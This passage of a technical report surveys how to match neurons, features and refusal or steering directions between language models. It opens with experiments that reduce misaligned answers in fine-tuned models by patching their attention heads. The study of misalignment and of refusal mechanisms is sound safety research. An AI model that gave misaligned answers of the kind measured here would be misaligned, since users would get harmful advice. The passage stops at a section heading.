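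The selected heads also affected behaviour. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each sibling's top five heads with those of the parent, the share of misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23% in the medical model, from 51% to 13% in the finance model and from 42% to 11% in the sports model. Each selected set reduced misalignment more than any of the ten random sets of heads they tried. These figures come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

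They then moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one sibling (the donor) to another (the target). For each prompt, they measured how strongly the target favoured a misaligned answer over an aligned one. The baseline for recovery here is the target with the parent's heads in place. The last column of the table is calculated from their average scores.

| Donor and target | Average of the recoveries for each prompt | 95% interval | Recovery from average scores |
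|---|---|---|---|
| Medical to finance | 0.59 | 0.42 to 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Medical to sports | 0.83 | 0.57 to 1.08 | 0.81 |
| Finance to medical | 1.10 | 0.74 to 1.47 | 1.02 |
| Finance to sports | 1.04 | 0.76 to 1.34 | 1.09 |
| Sports to medical | 1.19 | 0.78 to 1.67 | 0.96 |
| Sports to finance | 0.98 | 0.79 to 1.18 | 0.93 |

A recovery above 1 means the donor's heads had a larger effect than the target's own. This is no better than a recovery of exactly 1, because an overshoot also changes the target's behaviour. All three averages above 1 have intervals that include 1, so the excess could be due to chance.

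Small denominators explain much of the largest overshoot. On one prompt, the medical model's own heads changed its score by only about 0.02. The sports heads changed it by slightly more, which gave a recovery of 2.73. Averaging the scores before dividing gives such prompts less weight, which lowers the sports-to-medical figure from 1.19 to 0.96.

This doesn't remove the overshoot from finance to sports, which may occur because the donor's heads are stronger. The shared heads changed the average score by 0.12 in the finance model, 0.10 in the sports model and 0.06 in the medical model. The medical model, with the weakest heads, also gave the lowest recoveries as a donor. A component in the same position can therefore have the same kind of effect at a different strength, so a threshold or steering strength tuned on one sibling may need adjusting on another.

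Haseeb and Tahir point out that their result doesn't establish that the same heads would recur across separate training runs or architectures. Even within a single training run, coordinates may not stay fixed over long training. McCann took an autoencoder trained on the step 3,000 checkpoint of a Pythia-70m run and applied it to the final model at step 143,000. Explained variance fell from 0.91 to −0.86, and a fitted rotation raised it only to 0.73.

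## What survives a change of architecture?

Some individual neurons have counterparts in models with a different architecture, but the evidence is stronger for features, which a model can spread over many neurons. Models with different architectures can also share a general method of computation but carry it out with different parts. Most of these comparisons show only that two models respond to the same inputs, which isn't enough to justify transferring a neuron that the company uses to control refusals.

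### What each structural difference breaks

Layers of different widths can't match one to one, because the wider layer has neurons left over. The wider model may also divide a job more finely. Suppose one source neuron is active on k equally common kinds of dangerous request, and the target has a separate neuron for each kind. If these neurons are simply on or off and such requests are rare, the source neuron's correlation with each target neuron is

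correlation ≈ 1 / √k

With four kinds of request, this is about 0.5, so a search with a stricter cut-off would report no match, even though the four neurons together do the same job.

In a deeper or shallower model, a neuron's role can move to another layer or split across several. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared the six-layer Pythia-70m with the twelve-layer Pythia-160m and found that layers 2 and 3 of the smaller model were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the larger one. Relative depth is therefore a useful guide to where a counterpart might be, but searching only one target layer could miss part of it.

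The neurons themselves can also work differently. A plain neuron applies f to one weighted sum of its inputs. A neuron in a gated layer multiplies the result by a second weighted sum, with its own incoming weights u:

a = f(w · x) × (u · x)

The second factor can be negative, so a gated neuron can push the residual stream in either direction along its outgoing weights. A plain neuron can push in only one direction if f turns negative values into zero. One gated neuron could therefore replace two plain neurons, neither of which would match it exactly.

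A mixture-of-experts model replaces feed-forward layers with sets of smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A neuron has no activation on tokens that the router sends to other experts. If several experts contain versions of the same neuron, each version is active on only some of the relevant tokens, and its correlation with the source neuron falls as in the formula for width. Switching off one version might also change little, because the router could send tokens from the next dangerous request to another expert. None of the neuron comparisons below includes a mixture-of-experts model.

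Models also split text into tokens differently, so there may be no shared list of positions at which to compare activations. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, handle this by keeping only the token boundaries that both models share and averaging each neuron's activations over the tokens between those boundaries. If one model splits "unlawful" into "un" and "lawful" and another splits it into "unlaw" and "ful", the whole word becomes one position. This loses detail. For example, a neuron that responds to the token "un" has no such token to respond to in the second model's version of the word.

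Replacing attention is the largest change. A transformer's attention heads can use information from every earlier token, while a state-space model such as Mamba keeps a fixed-size summary, called its state, and updates it at each token. Most of the safety neurons that Zhao and colleagues found in Llama2-7B-Chat are in the attention layers, and a Mamba model has no attention layers to transfer them into. It does have a residual stream, so researchers can still compare its features with a transformer's.

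### Neurons that match across architectures

Researchers first found matching neurons in image models. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues compared eight models, including transformers, image generators and convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. They created 1,600 images with a generator, ran the other models on them, and correlated the units' activations across images and positions. They kept a pair of units only if each was among the other's five best matches. They typically found about 50 shared concepts, including heads, hands, outlines and shading.

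Some matches were misleading. In one picture of a dog with no visible tongue, the matched tongue units in two models were active where a tongue would normally be. Both models had apparently learned where tongues tend to appear, so their agreement did not show that either had detected one.

The researchers also used matched units to edit images, for example to remove the beer from a glass. Editing units directly left visible flaws in images from large generators, so they set a lower target activation for the unit and searched for a generator input that would produce it. This is weaker evidence of control than switching the unit off, because the new input could change many other units too.

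Dravid and colleagues compared four families of language models: GPT-2, Pythia, Meta's OPT and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which has gated layers where the others have plain ones. They ran models of similar size on about 10 million tokens and kept pairs of neurons that were each other's best match. When they scrambled the text positions for one model, only about 20 to 100 pairs remained, so most matches depend on what the neurons respond to. But they set no minimum correlation, so a matched pair may be only loosely similar. Their counts therefore can't be compared with the 1% to 5% of neurons found to be universal between runs of one architecture.

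The number of matches grew more slowly than the models did:

matches ≈ c × N^α

where N is the number of neurons in a model, c is a constant, and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many matches, and their share of all neurons falls by 60%. The trend held from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, with a similar one in vision models.

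Dravid and colleagues explain this by assuming that models represent more features than they have neurons. Predictions improve most when the most useful features each have a neuron nearly to themselves. The remaining features share neurons, in mixtures that differ from model to model. Let s be the variance in a neuron's activation that comes from one feature, divided by the variance that comes from everything else. For the best neurons for that feature in two models, the expected correlation is

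correlation = 1 / √((1 + 1/s₁)(1 + 1/s₂))

If the feature accounts for four fifths of the variance in both neurons, s is 4 and the correlation is 0.8. If it accounts for one fifth, the correlation is 0.2.

The theory also assumes that a feature's usefulness falls with its rank r as r^(−β). The number of features with their own neuron then grows as N^(1/β), so the observed values of α correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. The researchers simulated networks built on these assumptions and recovered the predicted growth. This shows that the matching method works in such networks, but not that real models resemble them.

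On this account, a neuron for dangerous requests in general is more likely to recur than one for a rare kind of request. However, the language models in the study had only been pretrained on ordinary text, so the results don't show whether refusal neurons that emerge in later safety training would recur.

A matched neuron can be very precise. In one test, the researchers used a Pythia-6.9B neuron that was active on JavaScript and had a match in OPT to pick JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages. It scored 0.98 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while an unmatched neuron that was also active on JavaScript scored 0.09. They didn't test the matching OPT neuron, so we don't know whether it would do as well.

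### Features recur more reliably

A sparse autoencoder can separate features that share neurons, which makes the features easier to compare. Lan and colleagues ran two models on the same text and paired each autoencoder feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated best with it. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to spaces or punctuation, pairs with no top word in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. About 20% of pairs usually remained.

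They then checked whether the dictionaries arranged these features similarly. SVCCA finds linear combinations of the two sets of feature directions that correlate strongly, then averages those correlations. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, which differ in both width and depth, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for features paired at random. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features in each dictionary, gave only 0.195. A map between the two models may therefore have to stretch the space as well as rotate it.

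Scores for groups of related features varied. In the two Pythia models, features for emotions scored 0.83 and features for countries 0.72. Between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, the score for countries was 0.39, which could be due to chance. The main results include no group for harmful requests or refusals.

The models in each comparison used the same tokens and came from the same family, so the comparisons are a mild test of architecture. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have the same width and depth, yet the comparison between them scored only 0.3. It used a late layer, where scores were generally lower, and autoencoders of different designs. Those choices can evidently affect the result as much as a change in model size.

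A crosscoder makes the pairing step unnecessary. Researchers train one dictionary on the activations of two models at once, so each feature has a vector in both. If a feature's vector has a length close to zero in one model, the feature belongs mainly to the other. The company could use a crosscoder to check whether a feature for dangerous requests is present in its new model, but would still have to test whether that feature affects refusals there.

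### The same circuit with different parts

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared circuits in transformers and Mamba models. They first used sparse autoencoders to compare features and found that most were similar in the two architectures.

They then studied induction, which continues a repeated pattern. If a text has mentioned "Maria Lopez" and "Maria" appears again, induction predicts "Lopez". A transformer does this in two steps. At the first "Lopez", one attention head records that the previous token was "Maria". When "Maria" appears again, a second head finds the position with that record and copies "Lopez" from it.

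Mamba has no attention heads, but its induction circuits were analogous in structure to those in transformers. The main difference was that information about a token entered Mamba's state one position after the token itself, so an engineer who looked for it in the state at the token's own position would miss it.

Of the three levels, features have the best record of surviving a change of architecture, although these studies did not measure all three on one scale. A feature can recur without any single neuron playing the same role in both models, and most features remained similar even when Mamba replaced attention. The result for circuits is encouraging, but it comes from induction, a simple task with a known solution, and refusal is much less well understood.

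### Are models converging?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which offers a reason to expect such similarities. According to the hypothesis, models with different designs, data and training goals develop increasingly similar representations as they grow, because they all model the same reality. If this is right, transfer should become easier as models improve.

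Later work supports part of the claim. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, cite studies that found convergence across models of images, language and audio. They also cite Zeyu Li and colleagues (2025), who identified overlap in training data and tasks as a cause. This explanation is less ambitious than a shared reality, and it would make transfer harder between models trained on different data. Lukas Braun and colleagues (2025) raised a more basic objection by proving that, in simple linear networks, similarity of representation can be completely independent of similarity of function.

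Usama and Chang tested the hypothesis on 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ran the models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and compared their activations with a measure called CKA:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y contain the two models' activations, with one row for each problem and each column centred on zero. ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is high when pairs of problems that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other, and it can compare models of different widths. The table gives average scores for 14 of the models.

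| What they compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Layers before a probe could predict whether the answer would be correct | 0.875 |
| Layers after that point | 0.274 |
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of the 14 models solved | 0.830 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |
| Untrained models with random weights | 0.864 |

Usama and Chang conclude that models process their inputs in similar ways but produce their outputs differently. This would be bad news for the company, because neurons that control refusals have to affect the output. But they also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.274 for layers after the decision point.

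The result for untrained models suggests that much of the similarity comes from the common design of transformers, so high similarity is weak evidence of shared learning. CKA can also be misleadingly high when inputs are few relative to the model's width, and each of the two difficulty groups had only about 200 problems. Models were also more alike on hard problems under a second measure, based on nearest neighbours. In mathematics the pattern was reversed, perhaps because there are fewer correct ways to solve a problem.

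### Shared information may not control behaviour

Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether its answers would be correct, then applied the probe to another model. The probe's average accuracy was 66%, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so the shared signal was weak. The main text doesn't explain how a probe trained on a model of one width can be applied to a model of a different width.

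Usama and Chang then removed the part of each model's activations that best predicted correctness. Only 1.5% of answers changed, but this test used only the five problems that all 14 models had solved. On 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% of answers changed. They conclude that the models share this information but make little use of it when choosing answers.

That is reasonable for correctness but may not apply to refusal. A signal that an answer is likely to be right could be a by-product of working out the answer, in which case removing it would change little. But a signal that a request is dangerous has a more obvious use in a model trained to refuse such requests.

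Other studies have found a similar gap within a single model. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined how a model infers the expertise of the person it is talking to. The inferred expertise was easiest to read at layer 8, but changing it did not affect the output until near layer 36. There was no such delay when the prompt stated the expertise outright. A model often has to infer that a request is dangerous, so an engineer who chose the layer of the target model where danger was easiest to detect might intervene too early.

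A direction can also detect the same property in a new setting without controlling behaviour there. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) reports a direction that detects a source's authority, and this detection transferred almost perfectly between questions about states and questions about countries. But when the researchers used the direction from one set of questions to intervene on the other, it had almost no effect on which source the model followed.

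Activations can also affect an output that probes can barely read from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in vision transformers that count objects. Replacing activations in the middle layers changed the count, even though probes could read little about it there. A search for target neurons that respond like the source neuron could therefore miss some that control the behaviour.

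Shared information can nevertheless control behaviour in some cases. Armstrong and colleagues transferred refusal directions from one model to another, and the result depended on the data used to fit the map between the two. When the map was fitted to ordinary questions, the transferred directions recovered on average 54% of the effect of the target model's own directions. Adding harmful and harmless instructions to the data raised this to 102%, while a map fitted only to school mathematics problems recovered 2%. Random directions recovered at most 1%. These results are much better evidence for the company's plan than a high similarity score, because the researchers intervened in the target model and measured whether it refused.

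## How are the neurons of two networks matched?

Engineers usually match neurons by running both models on the same inputs and pairing neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Different methods can give the same source neuron different partners, even when they use the same measurements. Most methods return a partner for every neuron, even if no good one exists, so the engineer has to test each match.

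### From activations to correlations

The company would start with inputs that make its refusal neurons active, because a neuron that stays inactive has no pattern to match. It would then take four steps:

1. Run both models on these inputs and record each neuron's activations.
2. Reconcile the tokens, so that each pair of recorded values refers to the same piece of text.
3. Compute a similarity for every pair of one source neuron and one target neuron.
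4. Use the similarities to choose a correspondence.

For the second step, Dravid and colleagues averaged activations between the token boundaries that both models share. In *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, Shah and Khosla (2025) more simply averaged over each entire prompt, for 2,552 prompts. This works for any two models, but a neuron's response to one dangerous word in a long prompt has little effect on its average.

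The usual similarity measure is correlation, which ignores scale, so a target neuron with activations ten times as large can still match perfectly. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) used correlation to compare four image-recognition networks trained from different starting weights. It also tried mutual information, which can detect relationships that correlation misses, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

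Llama-2-7B has about 352,000 feed-forward neurons and Gemma-7B about 688,000, which makes roughly 240 billion possible pairs. The company's two hundred neurons are in only about 138 million of them, but some methods need the rest as well.

### Why one neuron can have two partners

Suppose source neurons A1, A2 and A3 have these correlations with target neurons B1, B2 and B3:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
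| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

One method repeatedly picks the highest-scoring remaining pair. It picks A1 and B1 (0.90), then A3 and B3 (0.70), which leaves A2 with B2 (0.20). The total is 1.80.

Optimal assignment finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Here it pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.70 = 2.35. Moving A1 to its second-best match lowers the total by 0.10, but it frees B1 for A2, which raises the total by 0.65. A layer of 512 neurons allows about 10^1166 one-to-one pairings, but standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all.

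The first method therefore matches A1 with B1, and the second matches it with B2. Suppose A1 is the company's refusal neuron. B1 is the target neuron that responds most like it, and optimal assignment matches A1 with B2 only because A2 has no good alternative to B1. The company cares more about A1 than about the total, so it should test B1 first and then B2.

A1's assigned partner can change even if A1's own correlations stay the same. For example, if the correlation between A2 and B1 fell below 0.30, the assignment with the highest total would pair A1 with B1 again.

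A third method gives each source neuron its best partner and lets several neurons share a partner. A1 and A2 would both match B1, and B2 would match nothing. Li and colleagues compared this method with optimal assignment. In the first layer, the two methods agreed for most neurons, especially those with high correlations, but where they differed, optimal assignment often chose a much worse partner. This might happen if one network uses six neurons to represent faces and the other uses five, because optimal assignment then has to give the sixth an almost unrelated partner.

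Even when each neuron could be matched with any neuron in the other network, the correlations in that layer ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. Some neurons therefore had no close counterpart, although the networks had the same architecture.

### Layers of different sizes

Optimal transport extends one-to-one assignment to layers with different numbers of neurons by letting a neuron split its match among several others. Each of the n source neurons holds an equal share, 1/n, and each of the m target neurons must receive 1/m. The method chooses the amounts Pᵢⱼ, sent from source neuron i to target neuron j, that minimise the total cost:

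minimise Σ Pᵢⱼ (1 − correlationᵢⱼ)

Every Pᵢⱼ must be zero or more, every row of P must sum to 1/n, and every column must sum to 1/m.

If the target has only B1 and B2, each of the same three source neurons has a share of 1/3, and each target neuron must receive 1/2. A2 matches B1 much better than B2, so its whole share goes to B1. A3 matches B2 slightly better than B1, so its whole share goes to B2. Each target neuron then has room for another 1/6, so A1's share is split equally between them.

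| | B1 | B2 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| A2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| A3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Column total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The weighted average correlation is 0.67, so the cost is 0.33. But two thirds of what B2 receives comes from A3, which has a correlation of only 0.30 with B2, compared with 0.80 for A1. The constraints require A3 to send its share somewhere, even though A3 has no real counterpart. An engineer should therefore check the correlation for each large entry in the plan.

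*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) turned this method into a measure of the distance between two layers. It adds up the squared distances between the activations of matched neurons, weighted by how much the plan matches each pair. The soft matching distance is the square root of the lowest total that any plan gives. If each neuron's activations are centred on zero and scaled to the same length, the plan with the lowest total also has the highest average correlation between matched neurons. For layers of equal size, the method reduces to optimal assignment.

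Soft matching also avoids a flaw in best-partner scores, which tend to make a wide layer look similar to everything. In an example from Khosla and Williams, two small networks have nothing in common, but each matches half of a third network twice their size. The best-partner score between the third network and each small one is 1, which wrongly suggests that the small networks are alike, whereas soft matching gives each of these pairs a score of 0.5.

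They also used the measure to check whether individual neurons align across architectures. They gradually rotated the activations of one image-recognition network and measured how well it matched another with a different architecture. The score fell as the rotation increased, so the original neurons matched better than arbitrary mixtures of them. This supports looking for counterparts for individual neurons, at least in image networks.

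An exact solution for n neurons takes time proportional to about n³ log n, so doubling the number of neurons makes it take slightly more than eight times as long. *Transport and Merge* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster approximation to match language models of different sizes and families. The approximation adds a term to the objective that favours spreading each neuron's share more evenly, which makes the plan less precise.

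They found that a small number of neuron pairs carried a large fraction of the total, and concluded that the models have sparse but aligned internal representations. This concentration is weak evidence, because an exact plan between n source and m target neurons never needs more than n + m − 1 non-zero entries, even if the neurons are unrelated. With 4,096 source and 2,048 target neurons, that is less than 0.1% of the pairs. The approximation spreads the shares over more pairs, but the main text doesn't show how concentrated they would be for unrelated neurons.

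### Matching layers as well

The engineer also has to decide which target layer to search. A common method compares each source layer with every target layer and keeps the closest, but this can match several source layers to the same target layer.

Shah and Khosla instead use optimal transport twice. They first match the neurons for every pair of layers and record the lowest transport cost for each pair. They then use these costs to match the layers, giving each layer in a model an equal share. If the source has two layers and the target has four, each source layer has a share of 1/2 and each target layer has a share of 1/4, so each source layer must be spread over at least two target layers.

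They tested this on pairs of Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 models. For each pair, they used the plan to reconstruct one model's activations from the other's on the held-out 20% of prompts, then averaged the correlations between the real and reconstructed values. As a control, they shuffled the layer correspondence but kept the best neuron matching within each pair of layers.

| Models | Two-level transport | Shuffled layers | Closest layer only |
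|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.505 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Qwen 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.477 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.511 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.524 |
| Llama 1B and Qwen 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3B and Qwen 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.346 |

Two-level transport scored highest every time, but shuffling the layers lowered the score by less than 0.05. The shuffled version still beat the closest-layer method for four of the six pairs. A score of 0.5 is therefore little evidence that an engineer has found the right layer. The transport plans are more informative, because they matched early layers with early ones and late layers with late ones, although the method didn't require that order.

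Matching the numbers in two residual streams one by one can also miss a similarity that a rotation would reveal. When Shah and Khosla allowed rotations in image models, one pair's score rose from 0.20 to 0.58. They did not try this on language models because it needed too much compute. Rotation also mixes the numbers, so the higher score no longer shows which single units match. The company should match activations inside the feed-forward layers instead.

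### Matching by weights

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) shows how to match neurons by comparing their weights, without running the networks on any data. If two neurons receive the same inputs and have the same incoming weights and constant, they produce the same output. But each neuron's incoming weights follow the order of the neurons in the previous layer, so the best match in one layer depends on the matches in the neighbouring layers.

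For networks with more than two layers, finding the best match for all layers at once is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore find the best match for one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and cycle through the layers until no match changes. This takes between seconds and a few minutes. A method that learns the matching by training worked best in their tests but needed far more compute.

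They judged a match by blending the weights of the two networks after reordering one of them. If λ is the share taken from the second network, then

barrier = highest loss over all λ from 0 to 1 − average loss of the two networks

where loss measures how badly a network performs. A barrier near zero suggests that the neurons line up. For wide networks trained on small images, matching reduced the barrier to zero. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, it reduced the barrier by 67%, and narrow networks still had barriers after matching. The test judges the matching as a whole, so a low barrier doesn't guarantee that any particular neuron has the right partner.

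This method assumes the two networks have the same architecture. Even then, reordering neurons is not enough for transformers, because their residual streams can differ by a rotation. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) fit one rotation for the whole residual stream and match the feed-forward neurons in the rotated coordinates. They match attention heads by comparing products of their weight matrices, which don't depend on a head's internal coordinates. They report the first low or zero barriers between independently trained GPT-2 models.

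Theus and colleagues can also align transformers of different widths. Differences in depth are harder to handle, and *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport* (2023) lists them as a limitation of the main methods, including its own, because these methods align networks layer by layer. *Deep Model Merging* (2024), a survey, cites a method that aligns neurons across different layers. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends weight matching to independently trained mixture-of-experts models. The company's new model differs in both depth and layout, so it would probably have to rely on activations.

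### Why whole-layer scores do not identify neurons

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Usama and Chang used to compare language models, measures the similarity of two whole layers with a single score. Rotating either layer's activations leaves the score unchanged. Khosla and Williams rotated the first layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Many of the original units detect edges, but few of the rotated units do. The two versions still get a perfect CKA score, so such a score doesn't show that any individual neurons match.

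Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show why CKA can be misleadingly high when inputs are few relative to a model's width: even unrelated activations get a positive score. In the simplest case, where activations vary equally in d dimensions over n inputs, the expected score is about

d / (n + d)

With 4,096 dimensions and 800 inputs, the baseline is 0.84. Real activations vary mostly in fewer dimensions, so their baseline is usually lower. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) therefore ties the baseline to this effective number of dimensions instead of the layer's width.

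Searching many layers raises the score further. Comparing a 32-layer model with a 28-layer one gives 896 pairs of layers, and the highest score will be above average even if the models are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling one model's inputs, so that its activations no longer correspond to the other's, and repeating the whole comparison. After this correction, the apparent convergence of larger models largely disappeared on whole-layer measures such as CKA, but inputs that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be close neighbours in another.

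The first of these results may depend on the models and the correction. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports that, in the BLOOMZ family of language models, a trend in CKA at the last layer remained after subtracting the average score for shuffled inputs. Neither result changes the main limitation, which is that a whole-layer score can help narrow the search for a neuron's counterpart but can't identify it.

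The table compares the methods.

| Method | Main assumption | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best partner | One target neuron can stand in for the source neuron | One correlation per pair | Wide layers look similar to everything |
| Optimal assignment | Every neuron has its own counterpart | Needs all the neurons in both layers | Gives leftover neurons unrelated partners |
| Optimal transport | Every neuron in a layer counts equally | About n³ log n per pair of layers | Forces weak matches |
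| Two-level transport | Every layer also counts equally | About L² n³ log n for models with L layers | Shuffled layers score almost as well |
| Weight matching | The architectures are the same or similar | Seconds to minutes in *Git Re-Basin* | Leaves barriers between narrow networks |
| CKA | There are enough inputs, or a baseline corrects the score | One comparison per pair of layers | Doesn't identify neurons |

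### How to test a match

The first test is to choose partners on one set of inputs and measure the correlations on another, as *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) does for best-partner matching. If N target neurons are unrelated to the source neuron and the engineer uses T independent inputs, the highest correlation to arise by luck will be roughly

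√(2 ln N / T)

With 352,000 unrelated target neurons, the highest correlation expected by chance is about 0.36 for 200 prompts and 0.11 for 2,000. Chance correlations can be higher for neurons that are rarely active. If two unrelated neurons each respond to only one of the 200 prompts, and it is the same prompt, their correlation is 1. On new prompts, the correlation of an accidental match should fall to around zero.

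A random-pair baseline shows how high a correlation the search would produce by chance. The engineer shuffles the prompts for one model, repeats the entire search and records the best correlation. After many repetitions,

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If none of 999 shuffles scores as high as the real match, p is 0.001. The company needs a strict cut-off because it is testing 200 neurons, and at p = 0.05 about ten would pass even if none had a counterpart. It should also shuffle whole prompts instead of single tokens, since tokens from the same text are not independent.

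Shuffling can show that two neurons are related, but not that the match is specific to them. For example, both might be more active on long prompts. The rotated baseline that Gurnee and colleagues used is stricter here, because random mixtures of neurons also pick up such general patterns. A match that beats both baselines is more convincing.

The engineer should also check that the two neurons in a pair are each other's best match. In the three-by-three example, this is true of A1 and B1, and of A3 and B3. A2 fails because its best match is B1, whose best match is A1. The optimal assignment's pairing of A1 with B2 also fails, because A1 matches B1 better. A neuron can fail this test and still have a counterpart, since near-duplicates in one network can share the same best match in the other.

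Finally, the match should stay the same when the inputs change. To check this, the engineer can repeat the search on random subsets of the prompts, then on other languages and other kinds of dangerous request. A1's correlations with B1 and B2 differ by only 0.10, so a modest change in the prompts could change which of the two correlates more strongly with A1. If A1 matched B1 on requests about weapons and B2 on requests about fraud, A1's function might be split between B1 and B2 in the target model, and the company would need to test them together.

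## Can a learned map carry a detector or steering direction to another model?

A learned map can carry a direction from one language model to another with little loss if it is fitted on prompts like those the direction is meant for. In the largest experiment described here, Armstrong and colleagues moved refusal directions between models from five families, and the carried directions worked about as well as the target models' own. Other researchers have had much weaker results. They used different fitting data and steering strengths, and some tried to suppress a behaviour instead of producing one.

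### Why researchers carry directions instead of neurons

A direction is easier to transfer than a neuron because it belongs to the residual stream, which every transformer has. A linear map between two residual streams mixes their coordinates, so it turns the output of one source neuron into a vector that usually matches no single neuron in the target. An engineer can still use that vector as a direction, because a direction only has to match the width of the target's residual stream.

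Refusal also depends on many neurons at once. Chen and colleagues recovered most of the aligned model's safety in Llama2-7B by patching about 20,000 neurons. A single direction can summarise a joint effect like this.

The company could turn its two hundred neurons into a direction. With activations aᵢ and outgoing weights vᵢ, they jointly add this vector to the residual stream:

Σ aᵢ vᵢ

The company could average this sum over dangerous prompts and over harmless ones, then use the difference between the two averages as a direction. It would then have to check that adding this direction to the old model has the same effect as forcing the neurons on. The experiments below instead used directions built from the whole residual stream, so they are indirect evidence about the company's neurons.

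### Three kinds of map

To fit an alignment map, an engineer records both models' residual streams for the same prompts at a chosen layer, usually at the last token. This gives two tables, X for the source and Y for the target, with one row per prompt. The engineer then subtracts each column's average from every entry in that column.

An orthogonal map, also called a Procrustes map, can only rotate or reflect the source activations:

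minimise ‖XR − Y‖² subject to RᵀR = I

The solution is R = UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition of XᵀY, a standard way of factoring a matrix. McCann fitted rotations of this kind between runs of Pythia-70m. A rotation keeps every length and angle, which limits how much it can fit noise, but it also can't stretch the space. In its basic form, it needs two models of the same width.

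Ridge regression can stretch the space and connect models of different widths:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

The penalty λ discourages large entries in W. Without it, a map trained on fewer prompts than dimensions could fit those prompts exactly and still predict badly on new ones.

An autoencoder map is a neural network that compresses source activations into a shorter list of numbers and expands that list into target activations. It can capture nonlinear relationships but takes more effort to train, and the added flexibility may not help much. Armstrong and colleagues compared ridge regression, which is linear, with a kernel map, another kind of nonlinear map. The kernel map predicted target activations slightly better, but the refusal directions transferred by each map had the same average recovery, 54%.

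A developer who maintains many models might prefer a common set of coordinates. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, project each model's activations into one shared space defined by anchors. Eleven models would need only 11 such projections, while mapping each model directly to every other would take 110 maps.

### Steering directions and probes need different rules

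Suppose the map from source to target is h_B ≈ h_A W + b, where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations for the same prompt. A steering direction d_A is a difference between two points, so the constant b cancels, and the carried direction is

d_B = d_A W / ‖d_A W‖

Dividing by the length lets the engineer set the steering strength separately.

A probe works the other way round. It has to give target activations the scores that it would have given the matching source activations, so the engineer needs a reverse map, h_A ≈ h_B Q + c. Substituting this into the probe's score gives

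w_B = w_A Qᵀ

plus a constant that the threshold can absorb.

The two rules can give very different vectors. Suppose the target model multiplies the first of the source's two numbers by ten, so (x, y) becomes (10x, y). The steering direction (1, 1) becomes (10, 1). A probe that adds x and y must divide the first number by ten, so it becomes (0.1, 1), which is about 79 degrees from the carried steering direction. If the map were a pure rotation, both rules would give the same vector.

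Sadeghi and Becker used both rules to carry directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with maps fitted on neutral text. The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over chance that the target model's own probe had. If that probe had an AUC of 0.90, for example, the carried one would score between about 0.82 and 0.86.

The carried steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker held the side effect on unrelated text fixed, so a direction couldn't do better just by disturbing the model more. But by their criteria, set in advance, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive. The result suggests that a carried detector is more reliable than a carried steering direction, at least when the map is learned from data unrelated to the concept.

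### Carrying a refusal direction

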